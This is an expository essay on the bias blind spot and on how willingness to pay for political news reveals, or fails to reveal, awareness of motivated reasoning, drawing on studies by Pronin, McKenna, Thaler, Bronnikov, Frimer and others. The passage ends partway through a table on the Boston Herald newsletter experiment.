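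In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Both students in these pairs then rated how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test, from 1 to 7. They gave their partners 4.3 on average and themselves 3.6. Nearly all of the difference came from the successful students, who gave their partners 5.0 and themselves 3.7. The students who were told they had done badly saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partners. People seem to notice bias most easily in someone who is rejecting bad news.

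### Why looking inward doesn't help

One explanation is that people use different evidence to judge themselves and others. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people looking for bias in themselves gave more weight to their thoughts than to their behaviour, but didn't do this when judging others. They also believed this was the right approach. Pronin and Kugler call this the introspection illusion.

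Suppose Dana, the Democratic voter, takes part in Thaler's experiment and rates her trust in a message that suits her party at 6 out of 10. If someone asks whether her politics influenced the rating, she will try to remember what she was thinking. She may recall that the claim sounded about right, but she won't recall deciding to trust it because she is a Democrat, so she concludes that politics played no part. She can't see Rick's thoughts, only that he gives higher ratings to messages that suit Republicans, so she concludes that he is biased. She could find the same kind of pattern in her own ratings, but she doesn't think to look.

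Introspection can sometimes reveal a bias. Someone who puts off writing a report can remember dreading it, which may be why the blind spot disappears for procrastination. Politically motivated reasoning is harder to notice because, as Kunda argued, a person who looks for the source of a belief will find the reasons she assembled for it.

The other part of the explanation is naive realism, the sense that one sees the world as it is. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), trace the blind spot partly to this. If Dana thinks she simply sees the facts about murder, she has to explain why Rick disagrees, and she will probably conclude that he is uninformed or biased. Rick reasons the same way about her, so both treat the disagreement as evidence about the other person.

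The wish to think well of oneself doesn't seem to explain why people see less bias in themselves than in others. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, gave 156 people a 14-item questionnaire that measures how much less biased a person claims to be than the average American, and also asked them to compare their abilities with other people's. Those with a larger blind spot rated themselves higher at using a computer mouse, but lower at difficult tasks such as juggling. Vanity should have raised both ratings. These people seem to have judged their own ability without considering that most people can use a mouse and few can juggle.

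Showing people how their bias works may not make them doubt their judgements. In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (2014), Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues gave participants a test and told them that they had failed. They then led some to judge the test's quality by concentrating on its weaknesses, while others used an objective method or chose their own. In two more experiments, participants rated paintings. People acknowledged that a strategy was biased but still considered the judgements they reached with it objective. A party supporter might likewise admit that she gets her news from a slanted channel, yet see no reason to doubt her opinion about crime.

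### Do clever people see more?

The blind spot is common and fairly stable. Of 661 Americans surveyed by Scopelliti and colleagues, about 85 percent rated themselves as less biased than the average American, and only one rated themselves as clearly more biased. The average gap was about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. When some participants from an earlier sample answered again eight days later, their scores were similar.

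Ability made little difference. People with more education or higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test had smaller blind spots, though the correlation with test scores was weak (−0.22). People who enjoy hard thinking had slightly larger blind spots, as Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich also found in 2012.

People who claimed to be less biased scored no better than others on six tests of decision-making, though they should have done better if their claims were right. In earlier research cited by Scopelliti and colleagues, including West's, people who recognised a particular bias in themselves were little or no more likely to commit it than people who did not, at least for the biases studied.

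Claiming to be unbiased seems to affect how people treat others. In another experiment, 178 people guessed the weights of 30 household objects, saw another person's guess, and then could revise their own. People with larger blind spots moved less toward the other person's guess.

The questionnaires themselves may produce some of the gap. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) considers this possibility under the name "conversational processes". Someone who is asked to rate herself and then another person may assume that the researcher expects two different answers, and it is more natural to give the other person the worse rating.

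### Partisans judging their own answers

In a survey conducted in three waves around the presidential debates, supporters of each of two candidates thought the other side was more biased than their own. Those who believed this most strongly were also more biased when they later judged how the candidates had debated. But these surveys compare one side with the other, and a person could be right that the other side is more biased.

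McKenna describes a 2003 experiment in which the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen measured people's bias and asked them about it. When people knew their party's position on a policy, they mostly followed it, but they said they had judged the policy on its content.

In the first of McKenna's own studies, 159 students estimated their chances of experiencing 67 events, such as getting lost or receiving praise from a teacher. After each estimate they saw how common the event was and could revise their answer. They moved 6.8 points on average when the news was good and 3.9 when it was bad. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much finding the figure optimistic or pessimistic had influenced them. A student who noticed her bias should report a strong influence when she moved a lot toward good news or only a little toward bad news. The students instead reported more influence whenever they moved more, even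 toward bad news, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. They may have misread the question as asking whether the figure itself had influenced them.

For the second study, McKenna recruited 378 Democrats and Republicans in the week before the 2022 midterm elections. They estimated each candidate's chance of winning in 14 close races, saw the forecast from the website FiveThirtyEight, and could revise their estimate. They then said whether their political preferences had affected the revision. People moved slightly further toward a forecast when it was good news for their party, but how far they moved was unrelated to how much influence they reported, for both good and bad news.

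In the third study, new participants each saw one earlier participant's party, estimates and revisions, and rated that person's bias. They saw more bias in people who accepted good news readily or resisted bad news. People's ratings of their own bias had not shown this pattern. Whether the two belonged to the same party made no difference.

An observer who knows someone's party can simply assume that anyone who moves further toward good news is biased. That assumption is right on average but can be wrong about a particular person. For example, a Democrat who ignored a gloomy forecast because she knew the state well would look biased. Unlike Thaler's messages, the forecasts also leave room for honest disagreement about the source.

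McKenna's other task, judging ballots, is cleaner in this respect, because a candidate's name shouldn't affect whether a stray pencil mark spoils a vote. 384 party supporters decided which of 40 ballots to count, half marked for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. Half of the ballots were unclear, and the rest were plainly valid or spoiled. After each decision, people rated how much their candidate preference had influenced it. Another 384 people, acting as observers, then rated the same decisions.

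| | Election forecasts | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| What people did when it suited their party | Moved 11.5 points toward the forecast | Rejected 2.3 of 10 unclear ballots for their own candidate |
| What they did when it didn't | Moved 9.9 points toward the forecast | Rejected 3.4 of 10 unclear ballots for the other candidate |
| Their rating of their own bias (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Observers' rating of their bias (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 2.0 |

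People gave the lowest possible rating of their own bias on 83 percent of ballots. Even so, those who favoured their own candidate more also reported more bias. Republicans were more biased than Democrats on this task, and they reported more bias too.

McKenna concludes that people underreport their bias, since they rated it lower than observers did. But the observers may have overestimated it, and they were worse at telling who was biased. The size of a person's bias accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in self-ratings but only about 5 percent in observers' ratings. So people seem to have known something about their own decisions that the observers didn't.

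These participants may have known they were biased because they were doing it on purpose. Anyone who threw out valid votes for the other candidate as a joke or a protest could easily have said so afterwards. McKenna attributes most of the relation to the most extreme participants, which fits this explanation. The result doesn't suggest that people notice the small, unintended bias that most of the research is about.

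### When people admit it

Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people were much more aware of their bias when the reason for it was moral. In their first two studies, 347 people judged claims such as "God exists" and "police in the United States tend to be biased against black people". They rated how strongly the evidence supported each claim, and whether believing it would make them a better friend or more useful to society. When people thought the evidence didn't favour a claim, they still believed it 17 percent of the time. This rose to 43 percent for the claims they considered most morally valuable, and they generally felt justified in believing them.

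For a later experiment, Cusimano and Lombrozo used two real studies from the 1990s of tipping in Houston restaurants. The methods were nearly identical, but one study found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers and the other found no difference. Participants read about one of them. People in this series of experiments acknowledged that moral concerns had influenced their judgement, and they attributed no more moral bias to others than to themselves.

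The result is hard to reconcile with the view that people need to be blind to their bias. According to Scientific American's *We're All Biased, but That Doesn't Keep Us from Making Valid Decisions*, one premise of that view is that people must believe they see themselves and the world as they really are. But Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants were comfortable holding some beliefs for reasons other than accuracy.

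The contrast with McKenna's ballots probably arises because people admit an influence more readily when they can defend it. Someone can comfortably say that she wants strong evidence before believing something unflattering about a racial group, but it is much harder to say that she rejected a vote because it was for Trump. The influence on many political beliefs could be described either way. A Democrat who doubts a study linking immigration to crime might deny that her party affected her judgement but agree that she was worried about the harm the study could do, so her answer would depend on which question the researcher asked.

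### What a denial can mean

If Dana says politics didn't affect her ratings, she may be right, she may be mistaken, or she may know better and not want to admit it.

Most experiments don't collect enough data on Dana to rule out the last possibility. In Thaler's experiment, the average gap was 9 points, with a standard error of 0.6 across 897 people. This suggests that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 18 points (0.6 times the square root of 897). So even if everyone had the same 9-point bias, about three people in ten would have shown no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction, by chance.

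McKenna's forecasting study has the same weakness, since it measured each person's bias from 14 races. Even people who know themselves well can't rate their bias in a way that matches a measurement that is mostly noise. This might explain why he found no relation between rated and measured bias in the forecasts but a clear one with the ballots, where each person made 40 decisions and some were heavily biased.

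Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. If half the participants judge a message that matters to their party and the other half judge a neutral one, the difference in their average judgements shows how much bias the political content produced. If people notice this bias, those who judged the political message should also rate themselves as more biased on average. The tipping experiment used this method, assigning some participants at random to read the uncomfortable finding. The method can show that a group is unaware of its bias, but not which members are unaware.

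It is harder to rule out that people deny bias out of embarrassment. Pronin's students denied being biased even after reading that most people overrate themselves, which should have made bias easier to admit. In McKenna's last study, 392 party supporters judged ten unclear ballots and could earn more by correctly predicting how many other participants would reject each one. Those who were harder on the other side's ballots also tended to expect others to reject more of them, so they probably did see those ballots as worse and weren't just helping their party. But nobody earned anything by admitting to bias, so embarrassment could still help explain why people chose the lowest rating for bias on 80 percent of ballots.

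Researchers can't pay people for honest accounts of why they made a judgement, because they can't check them. They can pay for accurate predictions, which they can check against data. Before starting, a participant could bet on how much more she will trust messages that suit her party than messages that don't, then do enough rounds to give a reliable answer. If she expected to be biased, betting on zero to look fair would cost her money. So if a large group bet on zero and then showed a 9-point gap, embarrassment would be a poor explanation, and most of them would not have known they were biased.

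## What does the price people put on a message show about their awareness?

People may deny their bias out of embarrassment, so economists look for awareness of it in what people will pay for a message. Bidding is less embarrassing because a low bid doesn't reveal the bidder's reason. A person's willingness to pay is the most she would give up to get the message. It should be lower if she expects to misread the message than if she expects to learn from it, and it might even be negative, meaning she would pay to avoid the message.

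### Why an aware reader might refuse a message

The instrumental value of information is how much having it improves a person's decisions on average. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, this value can't be negative, because she can always ignore the information and decide as she would have without it. She may skip a long report because it is tedious, or bad news because it is upsetting, but not because it would make her decisions worse.

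A message can make people's beliefs less accurate if their wishes affect how they interpret evidence. Suppose Dana, the Democratic voter, thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false and would like it to be true. When she reads about it, her wishes multiply her odds by 1.2, the average effect in Thaler's experiment. A strong report that would take an unbiased reader to either 75 or 25 percent, depending on its findings, takes Dana to 78 or 29. She is slightly off, but much better informed than before. A weak report that would take an unbiased reader to 52 or 48 percent takes her to about 57 or 53, which is further from the unbiased estimate than the 50 percent she started with.

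Under the scoring rule that Thaler used for trust ratings, reading a message raises a person's expected score only if the evidence in it is stronger than the effect of their wish. For Dana, the evidence would have to move an unbiased reader by more than about 4.5 points. If she knew how much her wish biased her, she would still pay for strong evidence but turn down weak evidence, including any message with no information in it.

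Awareness alone would not give Dana a reason to bid low, though. She also has to think that the influence of her politics is a mistake and doubt that she can correct for it. If she believes she can correct for it, she has no reason to avoid the message. Or she may know that she trusts welcome messages more and see nothing wrong with that, because she thinks Democrats are usually right about crime. Many of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants took this view of their moral beliefs. In either case, she is aware of the influence, but her bid would not show it.

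### One bid in round 12

Half of Thaler's participants bid for a message once, in round 12, and he gives the full results only in an appendix to the October 2020 version of the paper. After they guessed the answer to the question, he told them that the next message might have a black bar over the words "greater than" or "less than". They would have to rate the source either way. They could bid from −25 to 25 points, with a positive bid meaning they wanted to see the words and a negative bid meaning they preferred the black bar.

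A computer then drew a number between −25 and 25, with every value equally likely. If the number was higher than the bid, the participant saw the black bar and received that many points, or lost them if the number was negative. If it was lower, she saw the message and her points stayed the same. Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, after the researchers who described it in 1964.

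The best strategy is to bid exactly what the message is worth. Suppose it is worth 9 points to Dana. If she bids 15 and the computer draws 12, she gets the message when she could have had 12 points. If she bids 4 and the computer draws 6, she gets 6 points instead of the message. Either way she loses 3 points. Unlike an offer in haggling, her bid doesn't affect the price. It only determines which prices she accepts instead of the message, and bidding 9 means she accepts only prices above 9.

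This shows that an honest bid is best, but the incentive to be honest was small. An error of 5 points in the bid lowers the score by a quarter of a point on average, because the computer rarely draws a number in the small range where the error changes the outcome. The points were also worth little. Thaler averaged each person's points over the whole study, and an average of 90 gave a 90 in 1,000 chance of the $10 bonus. Even 25 points on a single page, averaged over at least 28 scores, were worth less than one cent.

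These participants never got to revise their guess, so the message could earn them points only by improving their trust rating. They knew that they would see the correct answers at the end, which left them little reason to bid out of curiosity. They also could not learn from experience how useful the messages were, because Thaler showed them their scores only when the study was over.

### What the message seemed to be worth

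A trust rating of 5/10 always earns 75 points. A participant who rates her trust at 7/10 earns 91 points when the source is True News and 51 when it is Fake News. She believes the chance of True News is 70 percent, so she expects 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = 79 points. But the real chance is 50 percent, so she earns 71 on average.

| Trust rating | Points she expects | Points she gets on average | What the message seems to be worth |
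|---|---|---|---|
| 5/10 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 6/10 | 76 | 74 | 1 |
| 7/10 | 79 | 71 | 4 |
| 8/10 | 84 | 66 | 9 |
| 9/10 | 91 | 59 | 16 |
| 10/10 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

Ratings below 5/10 work the same way, so 3/10 gives the same figures as 7/10. The gain she expects always equals the loss she suffers, and both grow as her rating moves further from 5/10. A bid of 25 makes sense only for someone who expects the message to leave her certain about the source.

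Participants bid before seeing the message, so they had to predict how much it would sway them. Thaler calculated that they should have bid 7 points if they expected to be swayed as much as people in the experiment were and believed they were learning something. The average bid, from 482 people, was 9.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.

People whose trust ratings varied more in the other rounds also bid more. If one person's ratings were typically 20 points from 5/10 and another's were 30 points away, the message would seem to be worth 4 points to the first and 9 to the second. Actual bids differed by about 1.8 points for a 5-point difference like this, with a margin of error nearly as large. This is weak evidence that people had some idea how much the messages would move them. People who took the task more seriously may have varied their ratings more and bid more without making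 any such prediction.

Bids on political topics were 0.57 points higher than bids on neutral topics (standard error 1.72), which is not a detectable difference. Thaler concludes that people know that messages influence them but not that their wishes distort this influence. He argues that they would have bid less for political messages if they had expected politics to make their ratings worse.

### How much lower should an aware bid be?

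Thaler doesn't report how much lower, but his figures allow a rough estimate. On average, political wishes moved trust ratings by about 4.5 percentage points, up for a pro-party message and down for an anti-party one. The scoring rule subtracts points in proportion to the square of the error, so an error of that size loses 100 × 0.045², or about 0.2 points. Someone who otherwise believed that she was learning from the messages, and who predicted her political tilt perfectly, should have bid about 0.2 points less on a political topic, a difference worth less than a hundredth of a cent.

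The 95 percent range for the difference in bids runs from about −2.8 to 3.9 points. Both −0.2 and zero are well inside it, so we can't tell from these bids whether everyone foresaw the tilt or nobody did. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points with the same method would require more than a quarter of a million people. With 482 people, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting perfect awareness only if the tilt were about 22 points in each direction, five times its actual size.

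Stronger partisans had more to lose, but not enough to change this. The estimated gap between pro-party and anti-party ratings is about 14 points for someone who gave one party 100 out of 100 and the other zero. Her tilt of 7 points would lose her half a point. An average can also hide a minority with a severe bias. If one person in ten had a tilt of 45 points and everyone else had none, the average tilt would still be 4.5 points, but the average loss would be 2 points. The range of estimates also includes that possibility.

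Participants lost more by trusting false messages more than true ones, about 3 points per political message. On neutral topics they trusted true messages slightly more, if anything, so the full difference between political and neutral topics may have been a little larger. If every participant had foreseen this loss, political bids should have been at least 3 points lower. That is just outside the range, so the bids count narrowly against everyone having foreseen the whole loss. If half of them had foreseen it, the difference would have been about 1.5 points, which these data can't distinguish from zero.

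Someone who foresaw this loss would probably act to avoid it. To foresee it, Dana would have to suspect both that her guess about the murder rate was too low and that she would welcome a message saying it was too high. If she suspected this when she guessed, she could have guessed higher.

The bids are stronger evidence of a different mistake, which was to expect the messages to help. Participants expected this on every kind of topic, but the messages made their scores worse. They averaged 66.4 points per rating in rounds 2 to 12, against the 75 they would have earned by always answering 5/10. Someone who knew that the messages were empty should have bid nothing, or less than nothing if she doubted that she could ignore them, but the average bid was 9, far above either. However, this is a mistake about probability that people also made on neutral topics, and someone with no political feelings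 could make it.

A more sensitive test would make the tilt more costly. Higher stakes would only make people more attentive, since they would raise the value of every point equally. The experimenter could instead ask for a bid in every round, or have people bet on the size of their own trust gap. Someone who bets that she has no gap when hers is 9 points is wrong by 9 points, while the same mistake barely affects what the message is worth in the bidding round.

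### Can people price information at all?

To infer awareness from bids, we have to assume that people can roughly work out what information is worth to them. Andrea La Nauze and Erica Myers (2023) tested that assumption in *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?* They gave a representative sample of 1,902 American adults a budget and asked them to choose between a package of efficient light bulbs and a package of less efficient ones at a series of prices. Each choice was equally likely to become a real purchase. Participants then stated what they would pay, or would have to be paid, to see how much electricity each bulb used and how long it lasted. Some of them saw this information and chose again.

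Information had a value in this experiment if it led someone to buy a different package. Suppose a shopper would pay $3 extra for the efficient bulbs before reading the figures and $10 extra afterwards. If the efficient package costs $6 more, she buys it only if she has read the figures, which make her $10 − $6 = $4 better off. If it costs $2 more, she buys it either way, and the figures are worth nothing to her.

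People can't know beforehand whether the figures in a message will change their minds, so even sensible bidders will often pay too much or too little. These errors should cancel out across many people, and those who bid a dollar more should gain a dollar more on average. La Nauze and Myers found almost no relation between bids and gains (a correlation of 0.04), with some people bidding far too much and others far too little.

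A shopper who expects to learn nothing useful might reasonably pay to avoid the effort of reading, so a negative bid doesn't prove that someone expects to misread the information. To measure this effort, the researchers asked people how much they would want to be paid to read similar figures about obsolete bulbs and answer a question. Those figures could not help with any purchase, so the price reflected only the effort. Effort matters less in Thaler's experiment, because the message was a single line and people had to rate the source whether or not they saw it.

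La Nauze and Myers measured people's beliefs about the running costs and concluded that mistaken beliefs didn't explain the undervaluing. Undervaluing was correlated with people's initial attitudes to energy efficiency and with characteristics that tend to go with political leaning. La Nauze and Myers suggest that confirmation bias and motivated reasoning may contribute, but their evidence is correlational because they didn't vary anyone's motives. Another possible explanation is that shoppers who already prefer one kind of bulb are too sure that the figures won't change their minds.

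Bids contain such large errors that it is hard to conclude much from comparing them. The researchers estimate that the best subsidy for reading the figures would be about $9 on a $20 package of bulbs. That subsidy should equal the average amount by which people who are undecided about reading the figures undervalue them. If shoppers can be that wrong about light bulbs, they are unlikely to adjust a bid by a fifth of a point for a political bias. Thaler's participants had even less reason to think carefully, because their bids were worth a fraction of a cent. His standard errors imply that their bids had a standard deviation of about 17 points, slightly more than if they had picked numbers at random from the whole scale. The average bid was close to the theoretical 7, but people with only a vague sense that the message was useful might also have picked a moderate positive number.

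### Would an aware person want less information?

In Thaler's test, awareness lowers the price a reader puts on a message because she expects to misread it. She might also put a lower price on it because it could take away a belief she enjoys. The economist Egor Bronnikov models this second reason in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition* (2025), which extends earlier work by Andrew Little to the choice of whether to look at a piece of evidence.

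In the model, a person forms the belief that best balances the evidence against what he would like to be true. Suppose the evidence alone would lead him to a bell curve with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly he wants the number to be higher. His belief is then the same bell curve, shifted up by $\alpha\sigma_0^2$. The shift is larger when his wish is stronger or when he is more uncertain, because the evidence then constrains his belief less.

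Suppose Rick, the Republican voter, has evidence that supports a murder rate of 54 per million, with a standard deviation of 10, but his wishes raise his estimate to 59. He can read a report as informative as everything he already knows, which would halve the variance. His wishes could then raise his estimate by only 2.5 instead of 5. If he is aware of his bias, he expects the report to give a figure of about 54 and expects to end up at 56.5, losing half of an error he enjoys. If he is unaware, he expects the report to give a figure of about 59 and expects to keep believing 59, with better evidence for it.

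An aware reader therefore needs some other reason to read the report. Bronnikov shows that he will read it only if

$$b \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \lambda \sigma_0^2$$

where $b$ is the report's other benefits minus its costs, and $\lambda$ is the share of the variance that it removes, which is one half in Rick's case. The right-hand side grows with the strength of the wish and with the precision of the report, since a precise report leaves less room for a pleasant belief. (Bronnikov writes in places that it falls with precision, but his formula and his first hypothesis both have it rising.) An unaware reader, by contrast, will read any report whose benefits at least cover its costs. From this Bronnikov predicts that aware reasoners will avoid information more than unaware ones, and he describes the prediction as relatively new to the literature.

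Two algebra mistakes in Bronnikov's paper make the difference between the aware and unaware readers look smaller than it is. First, he assumes that the wish shifts the belief by only half of $\alpha\sigma_0^2$, although his own formula for the belief gives the full amount. With the full amount, the unaware reader would pay a small price to read the report, because he expects it to confirm what he wants to believe, and so he won't have to stretch the evidence as far. Second, Bronnikov finds that awareness makes no difference to people who react differently to good and bad news, but only because the aware reader's equation is missing a factor. With the factor restored, the aware reader avoids information more than the unaware reader does.

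The prediction is less secure if the reader also has to act on what he believes. Bronnikov adds a penalty that grows with the square of the reader's error, and finds that an aware reader will read the report if the penalty is large enough compared with his wish. But this reader counts only the reduction in his uncertainty. If Rick had to guess the murder rate, he would expect the report to reduce his average squared error by 50. It would actually reduce it by about 69, because it would also shrink the error that comes from wishing. Bronnikov acknowledges that his aware reader underestimates the value of information this way. A reader who was fully aware and cared about accuracy would count the extra benefit, and might pay more for a strong report than an unaware reader would.

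Whether awareness should raise or lower the price people put on news therefore depends on how wishes bias beliefs. In Bronnikov's model, the bias applies once, to everything a person knows, and every good report weakens it. In Thaler's equation, the bias applies to each new message, so a stream of weak messages can move someone further from the truth. An aware person should buy strong evidence under either account, but only Thaler's gives her reason to avoid weak evidence because it would mislead her. In Bronnikov's model, Thaler's message would not mislead someone who understood that it was empty, since $\lambda$ would be zero.

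Bronnikov suggests an experiment on the question but reports none of his own. Researchers would give one group a short introduction to cognitive biases, their consequences and ways to reduce them, and then see whether that group chose less information than another group. He notes that they might need to separate the parts of the lesson, because teaching people to overcome a bias could change their bias as well as their awareness of it. The lesson might also do little to raise awareness, since most of the students whom Pronin and her colleagues warned still denied overrating themselves.

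## What else makes people pay for political information, or pay to avoid it?

People want political information for several reasons at once, and a bid combines them all. They may be curious, want to be right, enjoy reading someone who agrees with them, or dread reading someone who doesn't. Many people will even give up money to avoid the other side's arguments. When researchers have asked why, people have mostly given reasons other than expecting to judge those arguments badly, and their choices fit those other reasons better.

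Psychologists call the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views selective exposure. It is hard to measure from what people read in daily life, partly because they can only read what is available. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, give an example from the 1940 American presidential campaign. Researchers found that Republicans read mainly pro-Republican material while Democrats read equal amounts from each side, which made Republicans seem more closed-minded. But the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much on the campaign, so more pro-Republican material was available. Two psychologists who allowed for this concluded that Democrats had been more selective.

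### What each motive predicts

Suppose Dana, the Democratic voter, can bid for articles about crime. Different motives would lead her to spend her money differently.

| If Dana mainly | She should bid more for | She should bid less for |
|---|---|---|
| wants to be right | reliable articles that might change her mind | articles from careless sources |
| is curious | articles about things she doesn't know | stories she has already heard |
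| enjoys agreement | articles from her own side, even inaccurate ones | articles from the other side |
| dreads unpleasant reading | calm or cheerful articles | upsetting articles, whichever side they favour |
| distrusts her own judgement | strong evidence | weak evidence, whichever side it favours |

The last row follows from Thaler's equation. A weak article would mislead Dana whether or not she agreed with it, so she would have as much reason to turn down one she agreed with as one she didn't.

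Someone who only wants to be right may also prefer sources on her own side. A source that contradicts what she already believes will seem less reliable to her, as the newspaper did to Rick, the Republican voter. A source slanted toward her own view can also be more useful to her, even if she knows how slanted it is.

Suppose Rick thinks there is a 70 percent chance that murder rose under Obama, and he will win a prize if he correctly guesses whether it rose or fell. A Republican newsletter always reports a rise if murder rose, but if murder fell, it reports a fall half the time and a rise the other half. A Democratic newsletter does the reverse.

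If the Republican newsletter reports a fall, Rick can be certain of it, because that newsletter never reports a fall that didn't happen. There is a 15 percent chance that it will report one, and he will then change his guess, so reading it raises his chance of winning from 70 to 85 percent. The Democratic newsletter is worth nothing to him, because he will keep his guess whatever it reports. Even if it reports a fall, he will still think a rise slightly more likely, at 54 percent. He should therefore pay for the Republican newsletter and not the Democratic one, even if he doesn't care which answer is true.

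### Giving up money to avoid the other side

In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide, Frimer and his colleagues asked 202 Americans online whether they supported it. Participants could read eight statements against their own view and enter a draw for $10, or read eight statements supporting their view and enter a draw for $7. Sixty-three percent chose the smaller prize, including 64 percent of supporters and 61 percent of opponents. When the researchers repeated the study with 245 new people, 62 percent chose the smaller prize.

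The sacrifice was only a chance at an extra $3. Participants weren't told the odds of winning, but if all 202 were competing for one prize, that chance was worth about a cent and a half to each of them. They also had no neutral reading to choose, so we can't tell whether they were avoiding the other side or seeking out their own.

Another of their studies, run before Canada's 2015 election, helps to separate attraction to agreement from aversion to disagreement by using undecided voters as a comparison group. Supporters of the left-wing New Democrats were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side and less interested in hearing from Conservatives. Conservatives were also more interested in hearing from their own side, but about as interested as undecided voters in hearing from New Democrats. So the attraction was more consistent than the aversion.

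In a further study, people also preferred to hear from others who shared their taste in colas or aeroplane seats. They have little group identity to protect in such non-political choices, so some of the preference probably comes from the pleasure of agreement.

In *Avoiding Dissonant Information* (2023), Ceren Bengü Çıbık, an economist at the University of Warwick, recruited 1,000 Americans who described themselves as either "pro-choice" or "pro-life" on abortion. They read one article and answered questions about it, earning 10 cents for each correct answer. Çıbık then assigned them a second article that opposed their view and gave them a $1 budget to bid for one that supported it. They could keep whatever they didn't spend.

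About 43 percent of participants offered money to switch, and those who did offered 44 cents on average. Even if they expected to score better on a quiz about an article they agreed with, they would have needed more than four extra correct answers to recover 44 cents. Among those who paid, pro-choice participants offered about 40 cents on average, and pro-life participants offered about 10 cents more. Participants would pay the same amount whether the first article had supported or opposed their view, so reading one opposing article seems to have made them neither more nor less open to another.

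### The reasons people gave

Frimer and colleagues asked 236 people how interested they were in hearing someone explain a view for or against same-sex marriage, and what they expected to happen if they did. People who would be hearing from someone they disagreed with expected to feel angrier, to make more effort, and to be more likely to get into a fight or damage their relationship with the speaker. These expectations partly explained why they were less interested. Not knowing the argument didn't make people keener to hear it. In an earlier study, people knew less about why the other side had voted as it did than about why their own side had, which should have made a curious person more interested in the other side's reasons.

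Çıbık asked people to explain in their own words why they had or hadn't paid. Those who had paid used more negative and emotional language, such as "murder", "innocent" and "religion", while those who hadn't often wrote about keeping their bonus. She concludes that people avoid opposing material because they expect it to make them feel bad. This is plausible, but the difference in language may partly reflect what people were explaining, since someone explaining why she kept her money has no reason to use words like these.

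Wanting to avoid unpleasant reading also doesn't explain why people choose upsetting material from their own side. Levy, Shayo and Yanay tested this directly in a setting where nearly all the available material was upsetting.

### Whose suffering people will read about

Levy, Shayo and Yanay (2025), in *Paying Not to Know*, ran a preregistered experiment in Israel and Jordan in spring 2024, during the Gaza war. About 1,700 Israeli Jews and 200 Jordanian Arabs each saw the headlines of 18 CNN articles about civilian victims, including Israelis, Palestinians, Ukrainians and people caught in natural disasters.

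Participants bid between 0 and 100 points to read each article, and the researchers drew the price at random, as Thaler did. They then gave everyone a quiz on one article, with a prize of 90 points. They told participants that about 95 percent of people who read the article won the prize, compared with about 20 percent of those who didn't. Reading was therefore worth about 67 points (75 percent of 90), minus the effort of four minutes' reading. In Israel, 100 points were worth about $2.70.

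Compared with their bids for articles about Ukrainians or disasters, Israelis bid 15 points more to read about Israeli victims and 5 points less to read about Palestinian ones. Jordanians bid 13 points more to read about Palestinians, but no less to read about Israelis. Few people refused outright to read an article, and only about 4 percent of all bids were zero. Bids below 25 points were much more common, and people were 24 percentage points more likely to make one when the victims were from the other side rather than their own.

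The same CNN article could be about an Israeli reader's own side but the other side for a Jordanian reader. Comparing Israelis' and Jordanians' bids for the same articles removes the effect of the headline, photograph and writing. Participants still preferred reading about their own side by about 16 points, so a dislike of particular articles' tone can't explain the preference.

Levy and colleagues then considered other motives. The bids did not fit a desire to win the prize, because Israelis thought that reading the article they had bid least for would raise their chance of winning by 42 points, and the one they had bid most for by only 35. They did not fit curiosity either, because people bid more for familiar stories than for unfamiliar ones. Recent events might have been useful to know about, but the gap between the two sides' victims was nearly as wide for articles about events in the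 2010s (about 18 points) as for those from 2023 (about 22).

They weren't avoiding sadness either. They bid more for articles that other Israelis expected to cause negative feelings, and those who read about Israeli victims later reported feeling sadder than those who read about Palestinian ones. Fewer than 15 percent said that an article's sadness had put them off. People will apparently read painful articles if they are about their own side. But the question about negative feelings was general, so the answers don't distinguish grief for one's own side from discomfort at what it has done.

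The most common reason Israelis gave, chosen by more than 40 percent, was that it is important for Israelis to read certain things. Other Israelis had rated how important it was for Israelis to read each article. Controlling for these ratings cut the gap in bids from about 20 points to about 8, whereas controlling for familiarity, reliability or negative feelings left it at about 15. The gap was also larger among people who were very proud of their nation. Levy and colleagues conclude that group identity and a sense of what group members ought to read are the main causes of the gap.

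That may be right, but the ratings of importance don't prove it. People may say Israelis ought to read about Israeli victims because that is what they want to read themselves. The reasons also differed between the countries. More than 30 percent of Jordanians said the article about Israeli victims seemed less reliable, which someone who cared only about accuracy might also say.

### Accuracy against agreement

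To find out whether people want accurate or agreeable news, a researcher has to change one quality without changing the other in the same direction. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, did this with the *Boston Herald*, a newspaper that few of their American participants knew well. They told people about a report from the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of proposed laws. The report found that a Democratic plan for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs.

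The *Herald* had run one article that mentioned only the lost jobs and another that mentioned both figures. The researchers told half of the participants about the first article and half about the second. They then invited everyone to subscribe to a free weekly newsletter of *Herald* stories. A second experiment used a Republican health care bill, and this time the one-sided article hurt the Republicans.

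The researchers asked people how accurate and how politically slanted they expected the newsletter to be. The figures below show the effect of hearing about the one-sided article instead of the balanced one. Effects on expected accuracy are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. Of the people who heard about the balanced article, 16 to 19 percent subscribed.

| | Slant suits the reader's party | Slant suits the other party |
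|---|---|---|
| Biden voters: expected accuracy | −0.72 | −0.90 |
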